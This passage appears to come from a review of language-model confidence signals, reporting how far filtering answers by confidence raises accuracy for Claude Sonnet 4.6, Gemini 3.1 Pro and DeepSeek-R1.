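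The comparisons by Zhang and colleagues and Terven and colleagues all used models of 7 to 14 billion parameters on short factual questions. Some larger models lack confidence signals good enough to filter by. According to *Concurrent Criterion Validation of a Validity Screen for LLM Confidence Signals* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 92.7% of its test questions right, and 98.7% of the 30% it was most confident about. The same selection barely improved the accuracy of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 55.1%, so filtering by its confidence would have withheld its better answers.
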